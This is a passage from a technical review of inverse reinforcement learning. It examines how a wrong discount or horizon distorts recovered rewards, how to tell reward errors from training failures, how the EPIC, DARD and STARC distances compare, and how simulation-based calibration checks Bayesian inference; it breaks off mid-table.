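Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that if the demonstrator's discount differs at all from the learner's, inference with any human model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the recovered reward and the true one. All three standard human models are of this kind. The result holds in every environment except those where actions never affect the next state, whichever discount one uses to measure the distance.

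A distance of 0.5 is a very poor guarantee, because a learner that ignored the demonstrations and returned a reward of zero everywhere would be exactly 0.5 away from any true reward under which some policies are better than others.

The reason is the same one that made the shaped corridor reward fail at a discount of 0.95, and three states are enough to show it. An agent can go from the start to the end directly, or take a detour through a midpoint. Suppose the demonstrator discounts by 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9, and consider two possible true rewards:

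| Reward | Direct route | Detour, first step | Detour, second step | Detour's value at 0.89 | Detour's value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
| B | 1 | 89 | −98.3 | 1.51 | 0.53 |

The demonstrator behaves identically under rewards A and B, so the learner returns the same answer for both. At a discount of 0.9, however, the best route is the detour under A and the direct route under B, so the learner's answer must be wrong for one of them. Measuring at 0.89 instead makes A and B equivalent, but some of the learner's candidate rewards that it cannot tell apart at 0.9 lead to different best behaviour at 0.89.

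Reward B adds 89 at the midpoint and then subtracts nearly 100, which changes the detour's value by only 1. In this example, the swing has to be a hundred times the effect because the discounts differ by only a hundredth. A learner that favours simple rewards might never return Reward B, as with the odd reward on the slippery grid. The corridor learner could not make this mistake because it had only the meal's worth to infer.

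Still, a learner cannot simply look up the discount. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, which Evans and colleagues used to model temptation.

### The case for a shorter horizon

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a short horizon protects against overfitting. Their learner sees N state-action pairs from an optimal demonstrator with discount γ₀. It infers a reward using a discount γ̂ no larger than γ₀, and then plans with that reward and the same γ̂. The loss is the amount by which the resulting policy falls short of the demonstrator's, in the worst state, under the true reward and the true discount. With probability at least 1 − δ, according to their main theorem,

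loss ≤ [2Rmax / (1 − γ̂)²] × √( log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N ) + Rmax (γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)]

Rmax is the largest possible reward for one step, and |S| is the number of states. Π is the set of policies that are optimal at discount γ̂ for at least one candidate reward.

The first term is the error from limited data. It grows with γ̂, partly because of the factor 1 / (1 − γ̂)² and partly because, according to the paper, more policies become possible as the learner looks further ahead. The second term is the error from planning with the wrong discount, and it vanishes when γ̂ reaches γ₀. The paper calls this policy optimisation error, though it does not come from an optimiser stopping early. Since the first term rises with γ̂ and the second falls, the best discount may be lower than the true one.

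The numbers are less encouraging. For a true discount of 0.99 and an effective discount of 0.9, the second term is

0.09 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 90 Rmax

No policy's total discounted reward can exceed Rmax / (1 − 0.99) = 100 Rmax. The bound therefore allows the shorter horizon to lose up to 90 per cent of this maximum, even with no error from the data.

Keeping the true discount removes that term but makes the first one enormous. Xu and colleagues give about 10⁹¹ as the number of policies for long horizons. With that number, a grid of 100 cells, nine actions and 95 per cent confidence, the bound at a discount of 0.99 drops below the maximum possible loss only after about 4.3 million demonstrated actions. At 0.9 it takes about 43,000, or 430 for every cell. With fewer than that, the bound is uninformative at both discounts.

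The proof of the first term also has gaps. The appendix derives an error threshold that grows with the square root of N, but the threshold in the theorem shrinks as N grows. The argument also shows only that some reward close to the true one still fits the data. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, this is already guaranteed at the correct discount, because the true reward itself fits however few actions the learner has seen. Scarce data is a problem because many other rewards fit too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that picks one of the rewards that fit may not follow the bound.

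Their account of overfitting has another weakness. They prove that Π, the set of possible policies, contains only one policy when γ̂ is 0, but this result requires every candidate reward to agree on the best immediate action in each state. Without that requirement, a short horizon would not limit Π, because a reward for whatever the demonstrator does explains any deterministic policy even one step ahead, as Armstrong and Mindermann noted.

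### Four tasks and two algorithms

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid, each with nine actions and a 10 per cent chance of a random move:

- a 10-by-10 grid with four goals worth 1 each;
- a 15-by-15 grid with six such goals;
- a 10-by-10 grid with ten coloured objects, worth 3 or 1 depending on their colour;
- a similar grid where a cell's reward depends on its distance from objects of each colour, in a way that no weighted sum can express.

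They generated ten random environments of each kind and ran two algorithms. The first was Ng and Russell's linear programming method, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible. The true discount for this method was 0.99. The second was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which used a step limit instead of a discount, with a true limit of 20. They scored each learned policy by counting the cells in which it chose a different action from the demonstrator's.

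The best horizon was shorter than the true one for both algorithms, on all four tasks, and with every amount of data. With limited data, the errors generally fell and then rose sharply as the horizon grew.

In the theorem's bound, less data always strengthens the case for a shorter horizon, but in the experiments the best horizon was long when data were scarcest, shorter with a moderate amount, and longer again with more. Xu and colleagues explain the long horizon with the least data by noting that it lets the learner extend the demonstrator's behaviour to nearby cells it has not seen. That is plausible, but the bound does not include this effect.

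Neither algorithm isolates the effect of the horizon. In the linear programming method, the learner needs to know where the demonstrator goes next from each cell. Where it has no data, the modified algorithm treats the cell as a dead end and counts only that cell's own reward. A long horizon gives more weight to what lies beyond such cells, so this false assumption matters more. Some of the benefit of a short horizon may therefore come from limiting this approximation error rather than from reducing overfitting. To study the horizon alone, Xu and colleagues also removed the penalty that the original method uses to choose among rewards that fit equally well. A short horizon may have partly substituted for that penalty.

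For maximum entropy, they drew new demonstrations for each horizon and kept the total number of demonstrated states fixed. With 200 states, a horizon of 20 gives ten runs and a horizon of 5 gives forty, each from a new random cell. They did this to avoid a bias from cutting long runs into pieces, but the short-horizon learner therefore saw more starting cells. A fairer comparison would give every horizon the same number of starting cells and check whether the advantage remains.

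### Whether the results conflict

The two theorems cannot contradict each other because they concern different quantities. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, the learner has unlimited data and returns a reward that reproduces the observed policy at the discount it assumes. If the demonstrator is optimal and the learner then plans at that same discount, its loss on Xu and colleagues' measure is zero, however far the reward is from the true one. A large STARC distance means that the reward gives a badly wrong comparison of some pair of policies, but the learner may end up following neither of them.

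The two measures differ in the corridor with a discount of 0.7. The demonstrator discounts by 0.9 and walks to the meal. The learner assumes a discount of 0.7 and infers that the meal is worth 1.5. The table shows the true reward that two planners earn using this recovered reward, with the meal at different distances.

| Meal reached on | Best possible | Planning at 0.7 | Planning at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
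| step 4 (original corridor) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| step 6 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.590 |
| step 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.387 |

No problem is visible in the original corridor. In the longer ones, the planner with the learned discount gives up on the meal too early, and the planner with the true discount keeps walking after it should have settled for the snack. The two-step learner's reward fails more abruptly. It works perfectly with the learner's own planner in the original corridor but is useless with a full planner.

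This resolves most of the disagreement, but one claim is still open. Xu and colleagues say that a shorter horizon helps the learned reward generalise to unseen states. They tested the reward and the short horizon together, on unseen cells of the environment that supplied the data. They did not take a reward learned at a short horizon and plan with it at a discount factor of 0.99, or move it to a new grid. If that reward still beat one learned at 0.99 in those tests, the short horizon would have improved the reward itself. The five-cell corridor gives some reason to expect the opposite, though it is a poor guide to how often that would happen.

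This hardly matters for imitation. Xu and colleagues list three receding-horizon methods, including MacGlashan and Littman's, that shorten the plan to save computation, on the assumption that this makes the policy worse. The policy may not get worse if the agent keeps acting with the same short planner, because the recovered reward can make up for the short lookahead, as the unpleasant snack did for the three-step planner.

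### Learning the horizon as well

If a wrong discount is dangerous, the learner could try to infer it along with the reward. Xu and colleagues chose a horizon by cross-validation. They sampled 20 horizons, learned a reward for each from 80 per cent of the data, and kept the horizon that best predicted the demonstrator's actions in the remaining 20 per cent. It did nearly as well as a horizon chosen with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, and better than the demonstrator's true horizon. However, their results show that the horizon that predicts best is usually not the demonstrator's.

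Giwa and Lee tried to recover the demonstrator's actual discount along with the reward, using gradient ascent on the probability of the demonstrations. On a five-by-five grid, the estimated discount was generally within 0.02 of the truth when few cells had a reward and within 0.03 when many did. In one of the harder cases, increasing the number of demonstrations from 150 to 240 moved the estimate from 0.79 to the correct 0.80.

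This accuracy depends on restricting the reward. Under the entropy model, the formula from Cao and colleagues gives a reward that reproduces a single demonstrator's policy at any discount, so a learner with an unrestricted reward cannot infer the discount from that policy. Giwa and Lee's rewards depended only on features of the cell, and with five actions per cell, that leaves far fewer unknowns than facts about behaviour. They also used the path formula on a grid where moves succeed only 70 per cent of the time, the kind of environment where Gleave and Toyer warn against it.

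Several demonstrators with different horizons provide more information than one. If two of them share a reward and the learner knows both discounts, it can usually recover the reward. If the discounts are unknown, two demonstrators are too few in the corridor. The reward consists of eight numbers, and each demonstrator adds four unknown cell values and eight equations from its policy. Two demonstrators therefore give 16 equations for 16 unknowns. For any two different discounts the learner assumes, exactly one reward reproduces both policies perfectly, so the learner can't detect wrong discounts by checking the fit. Three demonstrators give 24 equations for 20 unknowns, and most wrong discounts then have no solution.

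*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* reports the same pattern in small test problems. In one, experts chose between a larger reward and a better chance of getting one. With two experts, every pair of assumed discounts had a reward that fitted the experts' behavior. With three, the researchers tried about a million combinations of discounts, in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination had a reward that fitted. The same was true in two other problems, where the experts weighed a small nearby reward against a large distant one, or a large reward against the risk of falling off a cliff.

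A direct extension of the linear programming method can assign the same discount to experts with different policies. Maximising the discounted likelihood of the data over the reward and the discounts together can miss the solutions that reproduce the experts' behaviour. The researchers instead searched over discounts in an outer loop and solved for the reward inside it, which needed at most about 100 trials in the problem with the larger-or-likelier choice.

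The linear programming version estimated the three experts' discounts in that problem as about 0, 0.35 and 1. The order was right but the values were wrong, yet the recovered reward had an average error of only 0.009 on new tasks. The maximum entropy version, which in theory can identify the true reward, had an error of 0.21 on the same problem because it got the reward of the starting state wrong. In the other two problems, both versions had average errors of 0.04 or less. Evidently, a method can get the discounts wrong and still recover a useful reward, at least in problems this small.

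All of this assumes that the experts have the same reward function. Suppose one person walks to the meal and another takes the snack. Both may value the meal at 1, with the first discounting by 0.9 and the second by 0.7. The same choices could also arise if both discount by 0.9 but the second values the meal at only 0.6. A learner that assumes a shared reward will infer the first explanation even when the second is true.

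## Can a failed policy be blamed on the reward?

Researchers usually judge a recovered reward with the retraining test, in which they train a new policy on it and score that policy by the true reward. A low score can mean that the reward is wrong or that training failed on a good reward. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give a simple way to tell which.

Ng's example is an autonomous helicopter. Engineers build a simulator, choose a cost function such as the squared distance between the helicopter and its intended position, and run reinforcement learning to find a controller with a low cost. Suppose the controller flies much worse than a human pilot. If it flies well in the simulator but badly in real life, the simulator is at fault. If it also flies badly in the simulator, the engineers compare its cost with the human's. If the human's cost is lower, the learning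 algorithm is at fault, because it missed a lower-cost solution. If the controller's cost is at least as low as the human's, the cost function is at fault, because it fails to give the better flight a lower cost.

Each result shows one fault without ruling out the other, because a learning algorithm can fail to find the best solution to a cost function that is also wrong.

### The helicopter test on a recovered reward

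Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrator's behaviour by searching for one under which the demonstrations score well against the alternatives the learner has tried. The demonstrator will therefore usually outscore the trained policy, and the test will usually indicate a training failure. That conclusion is correct, since a higher-scoring policy does exist, but it is weak evidence that the reward is any good.

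The learner that planned only two steps ahead recovered a reward of 0.3 for entering each of cells 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor. Three policies score as follows from cell 0.

| Policy | Score under the recovered reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the meal (the demonstrator) | 1.54 | 0.729 |
| Take the snack | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pace back and forth forever | 3.0 | 0 |

Suppose a badly trained policy takes the snack. Under the learned reward it scores 0.5 and the demonstrator scores 1.54, so the test indicates that training is at fault. If an engineer then trains the policy properly, it paces forever, and its true score falls from 0.5 to zero. The test identifies the reward as the problem only when it is run again, with the new policy scoring 3.0 against the demonstrator's 1.54. The test can detect a misspecified reward like this one only if the optimiser is strong enough to exploit it.

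Reusing the training demonstrations can also cause a false alarm. Suppose a picture hangs in the corridor, chosen at random from 1,000 for each run, and the learner is trained on 100 runs with 100 different pictures. It recovers the right reward, except that it adds 1 to the meal's worth whenever one of those 100 pictures appears. The recorded runs then score 2 × 0.729 = 1.46 each. The policy cannot control the picture, so even a perfect policy averages 1.1 × 0.729 = 0.80 on new runs, and the test wrongly indicates that policy training failed. Held-out demonstrations also average 0.80, so using them avoids the false alarm.

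Held-out demonstrations do not help with the two-step learner. A held-out walk to the meal comes from the same demonstrator in the same corridor and also scores 1.54, so the policy that takes the snack still looks like a simple training failure.

We can blame the reward only if we know that the demonstrator does better than the new policy. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10 takes the snack 9 per cent of the time and averages a true score of 0.71, so an optimal policy beats it even when the recovered reward is exactly right. Ng's engineers can see which helicopter flies better, but with a recovered reward, someone has to establish that the new policy is worse before its higher score counts against the reward.

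### Comparing rewards without training a policy

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compares the recovered reward directly with the true one. It points out that a wrong reward can also pass the retraining test if its errors affect only options that the agent has no reason to choose in that environment.

Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first puts each reward into a standard form:

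C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM₀

M(x) is the average reward for going from state x to a random state by a random action, and M₀ is the average of M over states drawn from the same distribution. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, γ²m − γΦ(s′) to the second, Φ(s) − γm to the third and γm − γ²m to the fourth, where m is the average of Φ over that distribution. These additions sum to zero, so shaping does not change the standard form.

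The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards' standard forms over transitions sampled from a chosen coverage distribution. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the correlation unchanged, so the distance does not depend on scale either. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

A small distance limits how much a policy can lose. If an agent follows the optimal policy for reward R_B instead of the one for R_A, its loss under R_A is at most

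16 K ‖R_A‖ × D_EPIC / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖ measures the overall size of R_A, and K measures coverage. The guarantee requires that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a transition that the distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the guarantee does not apply.

Even with full coverage, the bound is loose. For a uniform distribution, K can be as large as |S|²|A|. With 100 cells, four actions and a discount of 0.9, K can reach 40,000, which makes the bound 6.4 million times the product of the distance and the size of the reward. If each action leads to only one cell, leaving out the impossible transitions cuts that multiplier to 64,000. The evidence for EPIC as a practical measure therefore comes mostly from experiments.

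### The PointMaze results

In PointMaze, a simulated point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned one reward by regression on the true reward's values and another from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They learned two more from 100,000 recorded steps by an expert, using AIRL, which alternates between training a discriminator and training a policy. One AIRL reward depends only on the state, and the other on both the state and the action. The researchers also designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

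They then trained nine new policies from scratch on each reward. The returns below all use the true reward.

| Reward | EPIC, random policy's transitions | EPIC, expert's transitions | EPIC, mixture | Policy trained alongside | Retrained policies | Retrained, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | | −5.47 | −6.30 |
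| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, so anyone who judged AIRL by them would have called both rewards good. But new policies trained on the same rewards did about as badly as those trained on Mirage, even though the researchers had kept the best of five AIRL runs.

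The retrained policies may have failed because they optimised a bad reward or because they never optimised it. Gleave and colleagues report returns only under the true reward, so their table can't distinguish these explanations. They could apply Ng's test to the policies they already had by scoring the retrained policies and the policy trained alongside the reward under the recovered reward. If the policy trained alongside the reward scored higher, retraining failed to optimise the reward. If the retrained policies scored at least as high, the recovered reward fails to favour the policy that is better under the true reward.

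The same training algorithm succeeded on the true reward and on two learned ones, which is indirect evidence that the reward is at fault. This comparison resembles what Ng calls error analysis, in which an engineer replaces one component at a time with the correct answer and checks how accuracy changes. The algorithm can solve the maze, but an AIRL reward may be harder to optimise. The 95 per cent interval for the state-only version's retrained return runs from −27.3 to −27.3, so the nine policies performed almost identically. They may all have found the same wrong optimum, or all got stuck in the same place.

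EPIC gives the strongest evidence because it involves no policy training, and it measures both AIRL rewards as far from the true reward with all three samples. It does not show what caused the errors. A false human model is unlikely, because the expert was a program trained on the true reward. The cause could be ambiguity or the lag between policy and reward that EvIL was designed to fix. The regression and comparison rewards avoided both problems because their data gave more direct information about the reward and fitting them required no planning.

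Mirage shows that the measured error in a reward can depend heavily on which states the sample covers. A random policy rarely reaches the mirage and the expert almost never does, so the reward looks nearly perfect on both samples. The regret bound still holds because the best policy for Mirage spends its time near the mirage, which makes K very large. The mixture switches between the expert's actions and random ones, so it often gets past the wall and then strays, and its sample shows the difference between the two rewards. Since the rewards match everywhere else, the mirage must be what made the retrained policies fail.

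Gleave and colleagues also confined random moves to a tiny square that excluded the goal. The regression reward, which trains good policies, then had a distance of 0.71, while Mirage's was almost zero.

Outside benchmarks, the true reward is rarely available for comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards learned by different methods and trusting a reward more when more methods agree on it. But methods that share the same false model of the human could all agree on a wrong reward.

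### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC computes the standard form using pairs of states that no action connects. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object that a learned reward has arbitrary values on these pairs, because its training data contains no impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. In their simulation of an agent avoiding bouncing balls, policies trained on a reward learned by regression did as well as policies trained on a shaped version of the true reward, even though the regression reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was between 0.61 and 0.69.

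Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the environment. It put the same reward between 0.01 and 0.03 from the true reward. On a simulated robot arm, policies trained on a regression reward earned 82.3 and those trained on a comparison reward earned 32.8, yet EPIC ranked the comparison reward as slightly closer to the true reward. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 (with random actions) do little to indicate how much the returns differed.

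Whether impossible transitions should count depends on whether they will stay impossible. The shaped corridor reward that gave nothing for the meal shows why. The version that stores one number per cell and action has an EPIC distance of 0.58 from the true reward if every cell, the end of the episode and every action carry equal weight. This distance is misleading in the original corridor, where both rewards rank all policies in the same order, but it is a fair warning about the walled corridor, where that version fails. The version that depends on where the agent lands works in both corridors and has an EPIC distance of zero.

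The objection is weaker against the AIRL results. A state-only reward takes one state at a time as input, so a jump between two familiar states gives it no unfamiliar input. Wulfe and colleagues also note that PointMaze's true reward doesn't depend on the next state, and that rewards learned there tend not to depend on it either.

DARD works poorly in PointMaze. For a regression reward, it gave distances of 0.195 and 0.480 with the random and expert samples, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. Neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward in this maze, so small errors in the learned reward dominate the comparison. With time steps five times as long, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048. The researchers also could not exactly reproduce the earlier retraining results. Policies trained on their regression reward averaged −8.02, compared with the −5.47 that Gleave and colleagues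 had reported, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting small differences in retrained returns.

In another experiment, DARD helped to identify a training failure. Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 random reward functions for the robot arm and trained a policy on each. Some were close to the true reward by DARD, yet their policies earned low returns. These functions mainly rewarded reaching the target and gave little guidance along the way. Earlier experiments had shown that such policies eventually do well with more training.

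Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced the family of distances behind Skalse and Abate's sensitivity theorems. One version standardises a reward as

c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where E is the average over S′, the state that action a leads to, and V is the value of each state under any fixed policy, such as a random one. Because this distance takes the environment into account, both versions of the shaped corridor reward are at distance zero from the true reward in the original corridor, and the version stored by cell and action moves away from zero in the walled one.

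A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC's bound measures the loss relative to the size of the reward instead. Shaping can make a reward very large even when the best and worst policies have similar returns, so a loss that is small relative to the reward may still be most of the gap between them. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and found that their STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

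In a large environment, approximation error can enter the distance itself, because researchers have to estimate V, often with a neural network. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that estimating V brings back much of the computation that direct comparison should avoid. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two rewards that differed only by shaping. The correct distance was zero, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart, though the estimates did rank four rewards in the expected order. Similarly, when Gleave and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the closest equivalent of a reward, they got a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards.

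EPIC and DARD take less computation but need many transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues count at least 10,000 conceivable transitions on a ten-by-ten grid, fewer than 400 of which are possible for an agent that moves one cell at a time. They propose a distance with extra averaging terms that is more robust to such sparse samples.

### When the data miss the states that matter

A learned reward can fail to train a second policy even when it was fitted without planning. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, which came from a policy still in training. A program chose the preferred stretch using the same probability rule that the learner assumed, so the learner's model of human choices was correct. The researchers then froze the reward and trained a new policy on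 it.

McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's training between 1 million and 8 million steps on a simulated running robot, keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. More training improved the sampler but made the new policies worse. They suspect that a good sampler supplies mostly high-scoring behaviour, so the learner sees too little of the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with. The new policies were neural networks, so failures in training them could also have contributed.

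A second experiment rules out that possibility. A wall with a narrow gap divided a 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the true reward was for staying inside. The researchers solved for the best policy under each recovered reward (with a small entropy bonus) instead of training a policy. With a single reward network, some of these policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. When the rewards of five networks were averaged, every policy did at least as well as its sampler.

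The samplers had rarely gone outside, and single networks sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. The human model was correct and the planner exact, so the failures came from missing evidence and from how the networks generalized without it. Poor planning during inference is therefore only one possible reason the AIRL rewards trained one good policy and then nine bad ones.

A larger EPIC distance from the true reward doesn't always mean worse policies. On a ten-by-ten grid, the distance began to rise after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but the new policies did not get noticeably worse.

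*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a low enough average error on the data guarantees a small worst-case loss. But for any fixed level of error, however low, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward can meet that level and still produce a policy with a large loss. Suppose one transition in 10,000 takes place in a side room, and the learned reward is wrong by 10 there. This adds only 0.001 to the average error, but a policy trained on the reward may go to the room and stay there. Penalties that keep the new policy close to an existing one do not remove the problem.

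The same arithmetic can make a bad reward easy to repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that correcting the reward on a few transitions may be enough to restore optimal behaviour.

### What each measure can isolate

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining test | That the reward and the training work together in one environment | Whether a failure came from the reward or the training |
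| Ng's test with held-out demonstrations | Training failure if the demonstrator scores higher; reward error if a truly worse policy scores at least as high | Whether the other fault is present too |
| Exact planning on the recovered reward | Reward error, since training cannot fail | Large environments, where exact planning is impossible |
| EPIC | Reward error on the transitions sampled, including impossible ones | Whether the error matters in a particular environment |
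| DARD | Reward error on transitions that are roughly possible | How much a policy could lose, since it has no proven bound |
| STARC | Reward error that changes the ranking of policies in one environment | Other environments, and estimation error in large ones |

A reward distance cannot show whether an error in the recovered reward comes from a false human model, missing evidence, or a weak planner in the inner loop, because all three change that reward. It can still be used to test the planner's effect when the environment is too large for exact planning. Researchers would recover a reward with planners of different strengths and measure each reward's distance from the true reward on the same broad sample of transitions. They could then see whether a stronger planner brought the recovered reward closer to the true one, without training a policy on any of the rewards.

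## What tests on simulated demonstrations can show

A recovery test rules out a false human model as the cause of a wrong reward. The researcher picks one of the learner's candidate rewards, generates demonstrations by following the assumed human model exactly, and runs the inference algorithm on them. If the recovered reward is still wrong, the cause must be the computation, too little data or an ambiguous reward. If it is right, the algorithm works on demonstrators who follow the assumed model, but real people may not follow it. To test for that, researchers need simulated demonstrators with deliberate biases, such as those of Shah and colleagues, or real players, as in the Lunar Lander experiment of Hong and colleagues.

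### Recovering a known reward

The score must not penalize harmless differences between rewards. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore uses inverse learning error instead of comparing reward values directly. In its tests, this error fell as the number of demonstrated paths grew, as expected of statistical error. If the error instead leveled off above zero, something other than statistical error would have to explain it.

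A test with a single true value can make correct code look wrong or faulty code look right. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an unknown quantity whose prior has mean 0 and variance 1, measured once with noise of variance 1. The true value is 0, but the measurement is 2.1. Correct code returns an estimate of 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the truth is 1.5 standard deviations away. Faulty code that sets both variances to 10 returns the same estimate with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the truth is only about 0.5 standard deviations away. (The paper gives the standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, but those are the variances.) Researchers therefore need to repeat the test with many true values.

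Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, ran such a test on a model that infers how far ahead people plan in different situations. They fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated road, used each person's fitted model to simulate a new participant, and then refitted the part that chooses the planning depth. The rank correlation between simulated and recovered values was 0.90 for the change in depth between safe and dangerous moments, and 0.59 for a measure of how much depth depends on the situation overall.

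They also simulated people whose planning depth never depended on the situation, so both measures should have been zero. The overall measure still had a median of 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary simulated participants. It also correlated with the original participants' anxiety scores about as strongly as before (−0.24, against −0.17). The recovery test alone would have missed these false positives.

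### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian methods return a whole distribution over rewards, and simulation-based calibration tests whether that distribution is right. Talts and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Draw a true reward from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations from it.
3. Run the inference algorithm on the demonstrations and take L independent draws from the distribution it returns.
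4. Pick one number that describes a reward, such as the meal's worth, and count how many of the L draws have a lower value than the true reward. This count is the true reward's rank, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the computation is correct, the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Given the demonstrations, the true reward is a draw from the exact posterior distribution. The L other draws also come from that distribution if the computation is correct, so the true reward is equally likely to take any of the L + 1 places.

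The shape of an uneven histogram suggests what is wrong. A hump in the middle means the algorithm's distributions are too wide, and a U shape means they are too narrow. A slope means they are biased. If the draws are too high, for example, the true reward tends to rank low. Spikes at the ends can also appear when successive draws from a Markov chain are too similar, and keeping only every tenth or hundredth draw may remove them. In one of Talts and colleagues' examples, a fast approximation called ADVI badly underestimated the slope of a straight-line fit. The bias was obvious in the histogram, while a slower sampler passed the test on the same problem.

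Suppose the corridor demonstrator plans exactly, with a discount of 0.9 and β = 9.6. The snack is worth 0.5, which the learner knows, and the meal is worth 1. The learner models the demonstrator with the leaky planner that loses a tenth of the value at each step. After 100 choices, its distribution for the meal's worth is centred near 1.37 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the true value ranks below almost every draw. Over many repetitions, the ranks cluster at the left end of the histogram.

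Scarce data and ambiguity do not make the histogram uneven. If an optimal demonstrator walks to the meal, the snack could be worth anything below 0.729, so a single best guess may be far off. But a correct posterior is wide enough to reflect this uncertainty, so the ranks stay evenly spread. Poor recovery with a flat histogram therefore suggests that the data did not determine the reward, while an uneven histogram suggests faulty computation.

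A sampler that ignores the demonstrations and returns draws from the prior can still produce a flat histogram, because the true reward is again just one more draw from the same distribution. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the probability of the demonstrations under each reward, can reveal this fault. The true reward usually makes its own demonstrations more probable than a random reward does, so its rank is too high. Any function of the reward and the data is valid, so even a rough approximation of that probability can work.

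Modrák and colleagues also warn that an uneven histogram does not show where the fault is. The code that simulates the demonstrations, the code that defines the model, and the sampler must all agree, and any of them may be wrong. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. If one inference takes an hour, 1,000 of them take six weeks on one machine, although they can run in parallel.

The prior may also include many strange rewards, while the researcher cares about those that fit the actual demonstrations. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose testing the algorithm on rewards that are plausible given the observed data. The researcher draws rewards from the distribution inferred from the real data, simulates new data from each, and infers the reward again from the real and simulated data together, as *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes.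 If the algorithm is accurate, the ranks of the drawn rewards should again be evenly distributed.

### Checks against real behaviour

These tests cannot show whether real people depart from the human model, because the simulated demonstrators follow it. Researchers can look for such departures with a posterior predictive check. They draw rewards from the inferred distribution, simulate behaviour under each, and see whether the real demonstrations look typical of the simulated ones.

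The result depends on which feature of behaviour the researcher compares. The earlier demonstrator discounts by 0.8, but the learner assumes 0.9 and wrongly infers that the snack is worth 0.717. In the original corridor, the learner correctly predicts that the demonstrator will set off for the meal 53 per cent of the time, so the check passes. In a corridor two cells shorter, the learner predicts 86 per cent, but the true figure is 95. A check that includes both corridors would detect the wrong discount with enough data.

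*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a failed predictive check may mean either that the model cannot produce the observed data or that the inference was inaccurate. Simulation-based calibration can help distinguish the two. If the algorithm has passed it, particularly around the observed data, a failed predictive check points to a problem with the human model or the set of candidate rewards.

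### When the planner's errors cancel

All of this assumes that the simulated demonstrations follow the human model. Generating them requires a planner, and the most convenient one is already in the inference algorithm. If it is used, its errors affect both the demonstrations and the inference, and they can cancel out. The table shows what happens in the corridor, where the meal is really worth 1.

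| Planner that generates the demonstrations | Planner used for inference | Demonstrator chooses the meal | Inferred worth of the meal |
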